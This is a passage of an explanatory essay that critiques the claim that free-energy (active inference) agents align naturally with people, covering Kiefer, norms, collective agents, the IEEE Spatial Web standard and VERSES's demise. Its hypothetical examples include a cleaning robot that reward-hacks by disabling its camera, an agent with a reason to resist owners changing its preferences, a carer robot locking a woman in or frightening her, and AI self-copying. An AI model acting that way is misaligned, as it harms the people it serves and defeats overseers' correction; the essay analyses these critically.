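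Using one's own states to interpret another agent's also works best when the two agents are alike. The agents could interpret each other's expressions because Yoshida and Man had given them identical "faces". A robot that works normally at 5°C might put itself in the place of a shivering child and conclude that nothing was wrong. Giving the child's needs more weight would not help, because the robot would still be mistaken about what the child needs.

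Needs can also conflict. An agent that feels half of its partner's hunger still has a reason to eat first when both are hungry. And people may be unable to punish a much more powerful machine for treating them badly, in which case it would lose the shopkeeper's reason to be honest. People and advanced AI systems are likely to differ in all these ways, so the simulations with matched agents are a poor guide to how concern would develop between them.

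### Kiefer on machines that value nothing

So far, a machine has counted as wanting something if its model contains a preference. Alex Kiefer, a philosopher who co-wrote the white paper, thinks wanting takes more than this. In *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025), he argues that ordinary software agents do not value anything, even if they minimise free energy. By "deep" alignment he means alignment of motives as well as behaviour, which is possible only if the machine has motives. He thinks it would be a disaster if machines without values or feelings replaced people, even by the standards of those who would welcome artificial successors.

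Kiefer's argument starts from physics, where free energy is energy minus entropy. A system that lowers its free energy tends to spread out over as many states as its structure allows. Kiefer treats that structure as a set of constraints, and knowledge as one kind of constraint. Knowledge is easy to store, since any lasting mark can hold it if something can read the mark. Desire is different, in his view, because it has to start movement from within. He compares living things to a fire. Someone who lays a fire only guides energy already in the wood, and the fire keeps itself going once lit. A living body is a far more complicated fire, with constraints that channel energy into growth and behaviour.

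Computers do not use energy in this way. A digital circuit holds each transistor in one of two states so that random fluctuations do not affect the program, though large enough ones would crash it. Kiefer argues that in an animal, small-scale variation helps produce what the whole animal believes and does, and that its physical and cognitive dynamics are one process at two scales. He calls this a strong form of "mortal computation", meaning computation in which the software cannot outlast its hardware. A digital agent is more like a sign made of flaming letters, where the message is in their shape and any other light source would work.

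Kiefer thinks this explains reward hacking. A cleaning robot that earns reward for detecting no mess can switch off its camera, and a pure reward maximiser has no reason to do anything else. People can become addicted to drugs in a similar way, but they can also change their habits, fears and deeper drives. A software agent can decide to rewrite its goals only to serve goals it already has, and those goals rest on a program it cannot rationally change from the inside.

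If Kiefer is right, the first of the six steps supports the conclusion even less than it seemed to, because software could minimise free energy and model people very well without having any motives to align. His view is also hard to reconcile with the white paper's network, because he sees a tension between easy, lossless sharing of knowledge, which digital machines do well, and the kind of computing that real agency needs. The white paper's roadmap does include brain-like hardware, so the plan may not be to rely on ordinary computers permanently. Kiefer thinks that hardware which computes with its own noise could already provide the right connection on a small scale, but he urges great caution about creating complex artificial life.

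One weakness in the argument is that living things also suppress noise. Cells correct errors when they copy DNA, and groups of neurons can average out one another's fluctuations. Kiefer accepts that the genetic code constrains living things, but thinks it is only part of the explanation. He does not say how much small-scale variation must affect an agent's behaviour for the agent to want something.

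It is also unclear why the source of the variation should matter. Suppose the gardener's program used readings of thermal noise from a chip instead of software random numbers. In a footnote, Kiefer counts this kind of change as a first step towards mortal computation. The gardener would still run the sprinkler as often as before, whatever the forecast, even if it now valued wet grass a little more.

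Kiefer would reply that a machine that merely looks like an agent may behave unpredictably in new situations, so people should not trust it. This is a real danger, but researchers can test for it by checking how the machine behaves when circumstances change, and living agents can also surprise us. Whether machines have genuine values matters a great deal to whether they deserve moral consideration, and to whether a world containing only machines would be worth having. It matters less for safety, because a software trickster could take the pensioner's savings without wanting them.

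### Is openness to change a moral quality?

In the last part of his essay, Kiefer argues that the same openness that gives living things motives may also be the core of moral agency. If life's basic tendency is towards change, selfishness is learned, and an agent can unlearn it. He says that holding on to one's own structure no matter what is characteristic of cancer.

Kiefer finds similar ideas in moral philosophy. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person is not ruled by any one passion, and Kant thought that a moral agent acts on a principle that could move any rational being, not on inclination. Kiefer reads both as describing a kind of equilibrium, in which passing impulses no longer determine what an agent does. He also appeals to G. E. Moore, who argued that a complete factual description of a situation still leaves open whether the situation is good. Entropy measures what a description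 leaves open, and Kiefer suggests that this makes it a suitable basis for value. He thinks an agent that understands what its actions mean, but has no deep compulsion towards any of them, would be naturally aligned with people at their wisest.

The comparison with Moore relies on two meanings of "open". Entropy measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. Someone who knew the exact state would have no such uncertainty, but on Moore's view they would still not know whether that state was good. Aristotle and Kant also require more than freedom from impulse. Aristotle's virtuous person has to feel the right things towards the right people, and Kant's has to reject principles that not everyone could act on. The trickster might be calm, patient and free of strong passions, and these traits would help him trick people.

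Kiefer himself says that specific values work as constraints, so loosening an agent's constraints could weaken its refusal to hurt people as well as its greed. People who would not consider torturing a prisoner are admirable partly because they are closed to the idea. An agent that does not cling to its own form may also not be very attached to the human form.

He acknowledges some of the limits. On his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, and he does not think this refutes it. He accepts that agents probably also need to be of comparable scale to agree on particular goals, and that they need a similar culture and history to agree on finer matters such as politics. He calls the openness he recommends an ideal that is perhaps almost purely formal.

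The one real advantage of an open agent is that it would be easier to correct. The agent that strongly preferred outcome A had a reason to stop its owners from changing its preferences. If it gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each, both of its plans would have a risk of 0.368 nats, and it would have no reason to resist. Its owners could redirect it from stealing a hospital's medicine to delivering that medicine, but anyone else who gained access could switch the agent back just as easily.

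## Cooperative norms and groups that act as one agent

The owner of a machine may be able to rewrite its preferences, but people can't rewrite the preferences of strangers. They get along with strangers partly because both sides follow norms, such as queueing or keeping to one side of the road. Free-energy theorists explain norms as shared expectations. This account matters to the six-step argument because it is the closest they come to describing how agents could pick up preferences from one another.

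### How people learn what others expect

Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2019), in *Thinking through other minds*, propose that people learn their culture's norms by inferring what others expect of the world and how they expect people to behave in company. A child at her first funeral may not know the rules, but she can hear that the adults have lowered their voices and see that they look round when she doesn't lower hers. Veissière and colleagues think people rely mainly on this kind of information to predict and organise behaviour. People also seem to want it for its own sake, since according to *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025) they will accept risks and costs to find out what others are thinking, even when they gain no direct reward.

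Working out what other people expect takes effort, because they also have expectations about what others expect of them. In *Regimes of Expectations*, Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019) argue that people save effort by storing some of these expectations in their surroundings. Their example is a pedestrian who reaches a red light at 4 a.m. with nobody around. In ordinary active inference, the pedestrian would consider only what crossing might reveal and whether it would lead to a preferred outcome. Constant and colleagues add a third consideration, *deontic value*, which an action gets from a cue that marks a social rule. The pedestrian can take the light as a sign of what a typical member of the community would do, without imagining anyone's thoughts. People maintain traffic lights because others obey them, and newcomers learn to obey because the lights are there, so the cue and the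 behaviour sustain each other.

Deontic value can be pictured as a weight that multiplies each plan's usual probability. Suppose crossing has an expected free energy 1 nat lower than waiting, because it saves time. Without the rule, the pedestrian would cross 73% of the time. If the red light makes waiting 20 times as likely as crossing before the pedestrian considers any consequences, the probability of crossing falls to 12%. The pedestrian would still rather be on the other side, so in this case the norm has changed behaviour without changing preferences.

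Constant and colleagues think culture can change preferences too. They treat preferences and values as expectations that a community passes on, and suggest that people acquire them by asking what trusted or prestigious members of their group would expect, as in "what would mother want me to do?" This gives the last of the six steps a mechanism that the white paper doesn't supply. However, it depends on people's evolved biases to notice and copy those with authority. A machine would need something similar, and its designers would have to decide whose expectations counted. A machine that spent most of its time with other machines might learn its preferences from them.

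### Which side of the road?

The account works best for norms whose main purpose is coordination. If drivers choose sides at random, two who meet will conflict half the time, and each has an average surprise of 0.693 nats about what the other does. If 99% of drivers keep left, conflicts fall to about 2% and the average surprise to 0.056 nats. The figures would be the same if 99% kept right. Each driver gains by conforming, whatever else they want. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in September 1967, drivers had to change what they expected of one another but not their destinations.

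Other norms are harder to explain this way. In *Maladaptive social norms, cultural progress, and the free energy principle*, the philosopher Matteo Colombo objects that Veissière and colleagues blur the differences between expecting people to do something, believing that people expect others to do it, and preferring to conform. A young man in a feuding village might expect families to avenge a killing, know that his neighbours expect it of him, and wish the custom would end. Anyone trying to end the feud would need to know which of these to change.

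Colombo objects mainly to equating an outcome's value with its log probability. If whatever reduces uncertainty is valuable, following a norm should always be valuable. But he points out that female genital cutting, open defecation, binge drinking and revenge are norms in many communities, and that people can predict them well. He argues that if the account of norms rests on the free energy principle, it can explain only beneficial norms. If it doesn't, it can also explain harmful norms, but it can no longer treat what is probable as valuable.

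Colombo considers the reply that harmful norms are experiments, and that a community might accept more uncertainty for a while to discover better ways of living. He answers that this seems to assume good norms replace bad ones over time, and cites the habits behind climate change as a counterexample. The reply also treats harmful norms as sources of uncertainty, but a feud that has lasted for generations may be very easy to predict.

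Defenders can escape the dilemma by separating forecasts from preferences, as in expected free energy. The young man could forecast revenge with probability 0.95, prefer it with probability 0.05, and take part because his neighbours would punish him for refusing. This seems right, but it means a norm can be stable and predictable without being good for the people who follow it.

In *TTOM in action*, Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2020) responded to their commentators by refining their concept of culture and giving more attention to differences between individuals and within cultures. They were also exploring how to add *affective valence*, meaning how good or bad something feels. This is promising because an agent that feels bad about a norm can weigh that feeling against the norm's predictability. But feelings can also support harmful norms, for example when revenge feels good.

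Enactivists raise a different objection. They think people understand each other mainly by interacting, without building models of hidden mental states. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* (2022) argues that *Thinking through other minds* contradicts itself by combining this view with theory of mind. Veissière and colleagues' reply also clarifies how their mathematics relates to enactivism. The dispute matters for psychology but has little bearing on whether norms are good, because a harmful norm can last whether people infer it or absorb it through practice.

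### A predictable caste system

Predictability alone doesn't make a social system good. A caste system can make social life highly predictable, since everyone knows who will do which job, who will marry whom, and who will step aside on a narrow path. Suppose the two robots that share one battery meet every morning, and the one with the lower serial number always goes first. This rule settles every meeting in advance, but it leaves the same robot without power every day. Taking turns would be just as predictable and wouldn't always leave out the same robot.

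The rota doesn't lower the group's total risk either, which is 2.408 nats a day under both rules. Each robot averages 1.204 nats a day with the rota, while with the serial-number rule one robot has a risk of 0.105 every day and the other 2.303.

The robot with the higher number has a reason to break the rule. If fights wreck the battery 40% of the time, as before, fighting would lower its risk from 2.303 to 1.033. A punishment of more than 1.270 nats would stop it. Once it believed in the punishment, it would yield every morning, and nobody would have to carry it out. An observer would see two robots with accurate shared expectations and no conflict, and could easily conclude that both were content.

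A machine that learned norms by watching a caste society could make the same mistake. It would learn that some people always step aside, and might then treat someone who refused as an error to correct.

### The easiest person to predict

A machine can also make people predictable without any norm. Imagine a home robot that looks after a woman who spends each afternoon walking, gardening, visiting a neighbour or reading, each with equal probability. If the robot knows nothing else about her, its uncertainty about her afternoon is ln 4 = 1.386 nats. It could study her, and notice that she gardens after rain and visits when the neighbour's car is back. If it learned to guess right nine times in ten, with its errors spread evenly over the other three activities, its uncertainty would fall to

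$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{3} = 0.435 \text{ nats}.$$

The robot could instead lock the doors. She would then have to stay in and read, and its uncertainty would fall to zero. It would also need a much simpler model of her, so restricting her would do better than studying her on both complexity and accuracy.

In the white paper, Friston and colleagues cite the related law of requisite variety, from Ashby, as a precursor of their approach. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many degrees of freedom as the system it controls. Engineers can meet this requirement by building more capable controllers, but a controller could also meet it by reducing the system's degrees of freedom, as the robot does when it locks the doors.

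But active inference agents are also curious, so they don't choose plans by predictability alone. Suppose the robot has no preference among the four activities. Its plans then differ only in how much it can learn. It gains 1.386 nats of information each day by seeing what the woman does if she is free to choose, and nothing if she is locked in, so it would leave the doors open. Its curiosity protects her less as it gets better at predicting her. Once it can guess right nine times in ten, it gains an average of only 0.435 nats by watching her. A stronger preference than this for keeping her indoors, perhaps because the carpet stays cleaner, would lead it to lock the doors.

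A designer could instead give the robot a preference for her freedom. For example, its preferences could assign probability 0.99 to her having all four options and 0.01 to her having fewer. Locking the doors would then add ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 nats to the plan's expected free energy, which is more than any gain in predictability could offset here. This is probably the best safeguard the theory offers, but it is difficult to specify because the designer would have to define what counts as an option and when the robot may remove one. The robot might leave the doors unlocked but frighten her into staying in. And if she developed dementia and began to wander onto a busy road, it might be right to lock them.

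The woman might also resist by shouting, breaking a window or calling her family, which would give a robot that preferred a quiet house less reason to restrict her. This reply is partly convincing when people can resist, but resistance gives little protection to people who are very frail or to anyone facing a machine that can easily overpower them.

Another reply is that a group needs a variety of members. The white paper argues for protecting individuality because each person knows things others don't, which also gives a network a reason not to make everyone alike. One of its natural examples is a school of fish, which can detect how light varies over a wide area even though each fish senses only the light around it. If every fish were in the same place, the school would lose this ability. Friston and colleagues also write that sparse connections between members often help them to specialise.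 Friston puts this more strongly in the interview *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*, calling dense connectivity "the killer".

But a caste system also has specialised members and sparse connections. Potters, priests and leatherworkers know different things, and rules about who may marry or eat together limit contact between them. A network that needs people to do different jobs could assign those jobs at birth. The argument from diversity is a good reason not to make people identical, but a weaker reason to let them choose how to live. It also justifies protecting people's individuality only while their differences are useful to the network.

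### Cells that know their place

Free-energy theorists often treat a group of agents as an agent in its own right. If the group has its own Markov blanket, they can describe it as minimising free energy. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor write in *An active inference model of collective intelligence* that, in theory, any agent could be made of smaller agents and also be part of a larger one. For example, cells make up a person, and people might make up a company or city that also counts as an agent. On this view, people and machines could form a larger agent, and one might hope that they would then cooperate as the parts of a body do.

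In *Knowing One's Place* (2015), Friston, Levin and colleagues simulated cells that assemble themselves into a body. Every cell has the same model of the target form, which predicts the chemical signals a cell would sense in each position. No cell starts with an assigned position. Each infers its place from the signals around it, moves, and releases signals that fit its current estimate. These signals affect what the other cells infer. The cells' predictions match what they sense only when each cell has taken its own place, so the group settles into the target form.

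The cells in the simulation share a model and still take on different roles, which is a good answer to the worry that sharing a model must make agents identical. However, the modellers gave every cell the same target form, so the simulation shows how agents could carry out a plan they already share, but not how agents with different plans would agree on one.

Real cells, which share a genome, also have strong evolutionary reasons to cooperate, because a skin cell's genes normally reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. Even so, mutations can cause cancer, in which a line of cells multiplies at the expense of the rest of the body. Because a tumour can persist for years, it would count under the free energy principle as gathering evidence for its own model, just as healthy tissue does.

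A few cancers can outlive their hosts. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial cancer when they bite one another, and its cells have outlived the animal in which they arose by decades. An AI system could be more like these cells than like a skin cell, because it could outlast the people in its network if someone can copy it to another computer or it can copy itself.

### Two agents looking for food

Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to show how a collective could arise from its members without a plan for the whole. They criticised earlier simulations, including the songbird duets, for making the collective inevitable. Some modellers gave each agent an expectation about its role in the group, while others put the agents in a world that contained nothing else.

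Their own simulation places two agents on a ring with 60 positions. Each agent has two equally attractive food targets, one of which it shares with its partner. At each step it can move one position either way or stay put. Neither agent knows where it is, but each can see its partner's relative position and last move. Each also has a chemical sensor that is more likely to fire in some parts of the ring than in others. One agent's sensor is reliable, while the other's is so weak that it is almost useless.

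Kaufmann and colleagues then varied two abilities. The first was a form of theory of mind, which they gave only to the weak agent. It knows what its partner wants, so it can use the partner's movements to work out where both of them are. The second was goal alignment, which made both agents pursue only the shared target. They ran each of the four combinations 180 times, with these results:

| Model | Weak agent learns from its partner | Agents pursue private targets | Weak agent's performance | Group's performance |
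|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Poor | Poor |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Better than in model 1 | No clear improvement |
| 3 | No | No | Worse than in model 2 | Better than in models 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Clearly improved | Best |

In one run of model 4, the strong agent worked out its position within 25 to 50 steps, went to the food and stayed there. The weak agent wandered until about step 150, when it made sense of its partner's behaviour and found the food too. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that paying too much attention to a partner can also be harmful, since a weak agent might follow a partner that is confident but wrong. They compare this with basketball, where novices put more effort than experts into keeping track of their teammates.

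The model 2 results matter for the six-step argument. Theory of mind helped the weak agent, but the agents still went to private targets about as often as to the shared one. They pursued only the shared target in models 3 and 4, where Kaufmann and colleagues had removed the private goals by hand. The modellers suggest that selection or learning could set the degree of alignment in a future model, and they expect it to settle above zero. Such a model would test more directly whether shared goals can emerge, although selection or learning would still favour whatever helped the group's score.

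Alignment improves this score by narrowing an agent's options, which makes the agent easier to predict. If an agent has two equally attractive targets, an observer has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about which one it wants to reach. Removing one target removes that uncertainty. Kaufmann and colleagues say that alignment helps by making goals less ambiguous. Removing goals does no harm to simulated agents, but people would have to give up their own projects.

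The group in this simulation is also an agent only in a very weak sense. Kaufmann and colleagues score it by imagining many copies of the pair, each in a separate world, and comparing the agents' positions with a distribution centred on the food. The group doesn't sense or act, and a whole run counts as one step of its inference. The researchers propose a version in which the group would act on its surroundings, but in this one no collective can make decisions for its members or resolve a conflict between them.

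They also describe shared norms as a step beyond goal alignment, because agents that recognise a norm don't have to discover every shared goal for themselves. They did not simulate this step. Shared norms could make coordination much easier, but agents could also follow a norm like the one that always leaves the same robot flat.

*Spin Glass Systems as Collective Active Inference* (2022), by Heins, Klein and colleagues, links the members to the group more exactly. It describes active inference agents whose collective behaviour matches a spin glass, a physics model in which many small magnets each point up or down and influence one another. The paper shows that the whole group can be described as performing a kind of inference. But simple changes to the agents' models or interactions break the match, so agents that each minimise free energy do not automatically form a larger agent that does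 the same.

### Does a group's success protect its members?

A group that acts as one agent may still treat its members badly. A healthy human body kills billions of its own cells every day. In the womb, a hand begins as a paddle shape, and the fingers separate because the cells between them die. These deaths are good for the body and presumably don't matter to the cells, but they would matter a great deal if the cells were people.

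The food-finding simulation gives a milder example. The weak agent did worse in model 3 than in model 2, but the group did better, so the change would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only the group's score. Alignment alone doesn't explain the weak agent's decline, because in model 3 that agent could also no longer learn from its partner.

Groups have more reason to protect members whom they cannot easily replace. Suppose protecting a worker would raise a company's free energy by 2 nats, and losing the worker would raise it by 5. A company that cares only about its own results will protect the worker. If a machine can take over most of the job, so that losing the worker would raise free energy by only 1 nat, the company will no longer do so. A network of people and machines could behave the same way, and as the machines improved, more people would lose this protection unless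 the network's preferences included their welfare.

People have a protection that cells usually lack. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people are far more autonomous than cells or neurons, and can shirk a group's demands to pursue their own goals. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them to a competitor. But it could also stop them from leaving by holding their passports, which would make its workforce even more predictable.

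## A common language for machines and the record of VERSES

Machines from different makers have no universal way to identify themselves to one another, share their observations and communicate which rules apply where they are. VERSES set out to provide one. The engineering half of the white paper's proposal is a common modelling language and a messaging protocol for the "Spatial Web", a network that would connect people, machines, places and objects.

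### What a message would carry

Friston and colleagues complain that most AI systems have to learn to divide up the world from scratch and cannot easily pass on what they learn. Nearly all of them work with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Friston and colleagues compare vectors to sound or light, because two systems can both use vectors without sharing a language, just as two people can both make sounds without sharing one.

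On their account, a message between agents needs a summary of the sender's belief, a label for the factor it concerns, and an address for where the belief came from. Suppose a rooftop camera watches a landing pad. It sends the probabilities 0.9 for "clear" and 0.1 for "blocked", a label for pad 7, and its own position. An approaching drone has separate evidence that favours "clear" by 3 to 1. If both started with even odds, the drone can multiply 9 by 3 to get odds of 27 to 1 that the pad is clear, or a probability of about 96%. The drone needs the label to know what the 0.9 refers to, and the address to avoid counting the camera's report twice if another drone passes it on.

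An agent's preferences are also a list of probabilities, so the same format could carry them. One drone could broadcast that it expects to land next on pad 7 with probability 0.99. The other drones would then know its preference, which might help them avoid a collision, but they would not start to prefer that it land first.

Friston and colleagues doubted that English or another natural language could do this job unmodified. They pointed out that AI systems trained to write prompts for language models often produced unintelligible strings. Since then, language-model agents have worked together in ordinary English, including the teams that shared a clinic and a computing budget in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments. A formal language would still be better for pooling evidence, because English sentences rarely include exact probabilities or a reliable record of who saw what.

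### The standard that IEEE approved

The white paper points to P2874, a working group at IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard. IEEE approved the group's Spatial Web standard, 2874-2025, on 28 May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It specifies a vocabulary for objects, relationships and activities, and a way to look up what is in a region. It also specifies credentials that control who may use a device or change its data, and a contract language that people can read and software can carry out. Its modelling language is called HSML, and its protocol is called HSTP.

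The IEEE P2874 Working Group's *Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance*, a set of slides on a draft of the standard, describes a system in which every place, organisation, person or thing can be a "domain" with its own identifier. A domain authority sets the rules for what agents may do in that domain. An agent's action is an "activity" with preconditions and consequences, and a contract ties an activity to particular agents, places and times.

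This differs somewhat from what the white paper proposed. In the slides, an HSTP message carries an activity and denotes a change the sender wants, whereas the camera's message was a belief about how things are. Friston wrote in a VERSES newsletter that the working group had designed the standard to support passing beliefs as well, and an activity could presumably consist of reporting one. But most of the detail concerns identity, permission and contracts. The slides define an agent as something that senses its environment, models it and acts "to achieve its goals", and leave the goals to whoever builds the agent.

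The standard's approval is not strong evidence of wide support. IEEE notes that its content is identical to that of a document the Spatial Web Foundation wrote, and Gabriel René, then the head of VERSES, chaired the working group. But NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has used the Spatial Web to make digital models of physical systems work across different platforms, according to *Spatial Web to the Open Geospatial Consortium*, which describes an October 2025 presentation.

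The standard is also unfinished in practice. *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved*, a 2025 announcement, describes six components. At the time, engineers were still developing the detailed standards for five of them, including HSML and HSTP, and nobody had written the recommended practice for governance. In December 2025 IEEE listed the main standard as active but showed no further projects for the working group, and in February 2026 the group's calendar had no upcoming meetings. The work may have continued at the foundation, so this is only weak evidence that it had stalled.

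### A drone that can read the rules

Suppose a city wants to keep drones away from a hospital's helicopter pad. Its rule might contain the following:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Domain | The air below 120 metres, within 300 metres of the helicopter pad |
| Activity | Flying a drone |
| Condition | Allowed only if the operator holds an emergency credential |
| Authority | The city's aviation office |

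Any drone that uses the language can look up the rules for the space ahead and find this one. If the hospital moves its pad, the city can edit a single entry. This is an improvement because most systems bury their rules in each application's code, as the abstract of the Knowledge Graph Conference's *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph* points out.

Suppose a courier drone is running late. It has a 95% chance of arriving on time if it cuts through the zone and a 60% chance if it goes around, and its preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to being on time. The shortcut has a risk of 0.017 nats and the detour 0.311. When the drone reads the rule, it learns that the shortcut is illegal, but neither risk changes because none of its preferences concern the law.

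The designer could add a preference that gives legal flights a probability of 0.99 and illegal ones 0.01. The shortcut's risk would then rise to 4.622 and the detour's only to 0.321, so the drone would take the detour. The protocol delivers the same rule with or without this preference, but the drone obeys it because of the preference in its own model, which the standard does not supply. A smuggler's drone could use the same rule to learn where it is unlikely to meet other drones.

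VERSES tested its technology on drones in Flying Forward 2020, a three-year EU-funded project. According to CIO Influence's *VERSES Completes EU Funded Autonomous Drone Governance Program*, the project had twelve partners and held trials in Eindhoven, Milan, Zaragoza, Oulu and Tartu. In Oulu, the VERSES platform mapped routes and landing zones by mobile signal strength, and in Tartu it monitored solar panels. VERSES's *The Future of Global AI Governance Webinar Series* states that HSML and HSTP enabled the drones to "interpret and abide by laws in real-time".

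*Creating the 21st century spatial ecosystem*, the European Commission's interim report on the project, is more cautious. It covers work up to May 2022, when the first experiments in interpreting rules seemed promising, and says the project aims to make drone regulations machine-executable only "as far as possible". The partners ran the flights themselves and presumably wanted their drones to comply, so the trials could show whether a drone was able to follow a rule, but not what it would do if it had a reason to break one.

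### Permissions and penalties

A defender of the standard can reply that the courier drone does not have to care about the hospital. Most drivers don't care for speed limits, but they slow down when they see a camera. According to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of urban air mobility*, Flying Forward planned an identity scheme for operators, drones, authorities and algorithms. These identities would let an authority grant permissions and work out afterwards who did what.

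The slides from the IEEE P2874 Working Group describe two ways for a domain authority to control an activity. The authority can approve the activity, prohibit it or request changes, or it can substitute a narrower version that it has already approved. Rules from a business, a state and a country may apply at once and conflict, so the system also has to represent those conflicts. In its webinar summary, VERSES adds that HSTP is based on permissions and that an AI system must comply with the rules to operate on the network.

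Enforcement of this kind can work on agents with the wrong values. Suppose the city intercepts a share $d$ of unauthorised flights, and an intercepted drone always arrives late. The shortcut then gives the courier a $0.95(1-d)$ chance of being on time. Once $d$ exceeds about 37%, this chance is lower than the detour's 60%, so the courier takes the detour even though it has no preference about hospitals or laws.

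Contracts could similarly help the two robots with one fragile battery. A contract that penalised cheating by more than the 1.270 nats a robot could gain by fighting would make both honour a coin toss. This is probably the best argument for a common protocol, because it could get self-centred agents to cooperate without first agreeing on what they want.

But HSTP can only refuse a message, and a drone can take off without sending one. The city therefore also needs radar and some means of bringing drones down, and if it intercepts fewer than 37% of unauthorised flights, the courier will take the shortcut again. A credential also shows only who vouched for an agent, which is limited evidence of what the agent will do next. Peter Stockburger, a lawyer at Dentons who spoke in the webinar, compared the standard to the grounding rules that made electricity safe. The comparison is less reassuring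 for capable agents because, unlike an electric current, they may look for ways round the rules.

Enforcement also serves whoever writes the rules. A village that uses caste to decide who may walk on a path could easily express that custom as domains, credentials and permitted activities.

### Policy work and an appeal to OpenAI

VERSES offered the standard to governments as a way to regulate AI. In June 2023 it released an industry report with Dentons and the Spatial Web Foundation. VERSES's *The Future of Global AI Governance*, an article on the same ideas, criticises regulators for concentrating on the companies that make AI systems and neglecting the systems themselves. It proposes "law as code", translating regulations into a form that machines can read and execute, and announces a test environment called the Prometheus Project. The article argues that AI systems must make sense of the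 world as people do before they can understand human laws and values. That may be true, but understanding laws and values does not ensure that a system will follow them.

The policy work included a rating system for autonomous machines. Its five levels run from reflexes to shared intelligence and closely follow the stages in the white paper's roadmap. Regulators would use the level to decide how to govern a system. The levels depend mostly on what a machine can do, so two equally capable planners could receive the same rating even if one designed vaccines and the other designed poisons.

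On 19 December 2023, VERSES published *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* in *The New York Times* (VERSES, 2023). The letter invoked a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. VERSES believed that it qualified. The letter reported an internal breakthrough that made active inference practical at scale, with performance "matching and often surpassing" the best deep learning, but gave no figures.

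The letter also states most plainly the idea that alignment comes naturally. VERSES wrote that its agents have a "natural drive toward homeostasis" and seek an equilibrium in which they "harmonize with others". Homeostasis means keeping one's own condition within livable limits, which an animal can do at the expense of others, as a lynx does when it eats hares. The letter offers no evidence that agents that keep themselves stable will also get on with others, even though OpenAI's promise applied only to a project aligned with its values.

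### Genius, Mastermind and AXIOM

VERSES launched its main product, Genius, in the spring of 2025. Genius was a software platform for predictions and decisions under uncertainty, aimed at data scientists in large businesses. The company reported on its news page that Genius had outperformed DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at the code-breaking game Mastermind.

In the standard version of Mastermind, one player hides a row of four pegs in any of six colours. The other player tries to guess the row, and learns after each guess how many pegs are the right colour and how many of those are in the right place. There are 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 possible codes, so the guesser starts with 7.17 nats of uncertainty. Each guess has 14 possible answers and can remove at most ln 14 = 2.64 nats on average. The game suits active inference agents because they seek information, but it is also easy for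 ordinary software. Donald Knuth published a method in 1977 that always finds the code within five guesses. Comparing Genius with that method would have been more informative than comparing it with a general language model.

AXIOM is a more interesting system. It learns to play simple video games by modelling the objects on the screen, and it enlarges its model when it meets something that the model cannot explain. VERSES compared it with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system from Google DeepMind, on ten arcade games with a limit of 10,000 steps of training. VERSES reported these results:

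| Measure | AXIOM | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, on a common scale | 77 | 48 |
| Steps needed to learn | 3,175 | 24,207 |
| Computing time | About 10 minutes | About 370 minutes |
| Estimated computing cost | $0.66 | $25.54 |
| Parameters | 0.95 million | 420 million |

Another firm, Soothsayer, evaluated AXIOM and confirmed large gains. These good results for such a small model support the claim that engineers can build efficient agents on these principles. But VERSES designed the benchmark, and a system that assumes the world consists of objects has an advantage in arcade games. DreamerV3's 24,207 steps are also well over the training limit, so that figure cannot come from runs that kept to that limit.

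None of this tested whether agents' values converge with one another's or with people's. AXIOM played alone for a score that the games defined, and Mastermind involved guessing a hidden code, not dealing with another agent that had its own preferences. In late 2025 VERSES reported that it had presented agents that could infer emotions. That is closer to the subject, but an agent could infer people's emotions and use them to deceive, without sharing their values. The nearest work by the company's researchers was in small simulations of theory of mind and empathy, where the modellers fixed each agent's preferences. A proper test would start agents with different preferences, let experience change those preferences, and check whether they became more alike. If people took part, it would also have to check whether their preferences had changed or the agents' had.

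### The end of AI work at VERSES

On 16 January 2026 VERSES announced that it was cutting its staff by about half to concentrate on its core market. On 10 February its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned for what VERSES called personal reasons, and David Scott became interim chief executive. On 18 June VERSES announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for other business.

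The board's stated reasons were limited capital, capital market conditions, the state of the company's products, and the time it would take to bring them to market and earn revenue. Scott said the company was already extremely short of cash when he took over. He had spent four months trying to raise money, merge with a partner or sell assets, but had not closed a deal. The chief operating officer and the chief technology officer resigned after disagreements with the board, including one over unpaid wages. Friston resigned as chief science officer, and the announcement gave no reason.

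The board's reasons count against the company's forecasts of how quickly it could turn the theory into products. They have no bearing on whether brains minimise free energy or whether agents come to share values, since a company can run out of money even if its scientific ideas are correct.

Even if the white paper's timetable started with the revised text of January 2024, sophisticated machines were due in January 2025 and sympathetic ones in January 2026, the month of the job cuts. VERSES had not deployed either at scale. The roadmap doesn't specify whether its dates refer to deployment or to a first demonstration. If a demonstration is enough, the small simulations of theory of mind might count towards the sympathetic stage. The company that set the timetable has left the field, though the date for shared intelligence is still several years away.

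Cboe Canada, the exchange where VERSES traded, suspended the company's shares on 19 June and began a 90-day review of whether to delist them. According to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026), VERSES was then worth about C$3.7 million, down from C$14.3 million in mid-January. The June announcement is the latest item on the company's news page. The IEEE standard remains valid without VERSES, but it no longer has the support of the company that did most to promote it.

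Work on active inference continues elsewhere, including at Stanhope AI, a London company that Friston co-founded and that builds adaptive AI for the physical world. *Funding supports development of adaptive artificial intelligence for the physical world*, an announcement by the investor Paladin Capital Group, reports new funding for the company, plans for more field trials in 2026, and interest from defence and aerospace organisations.
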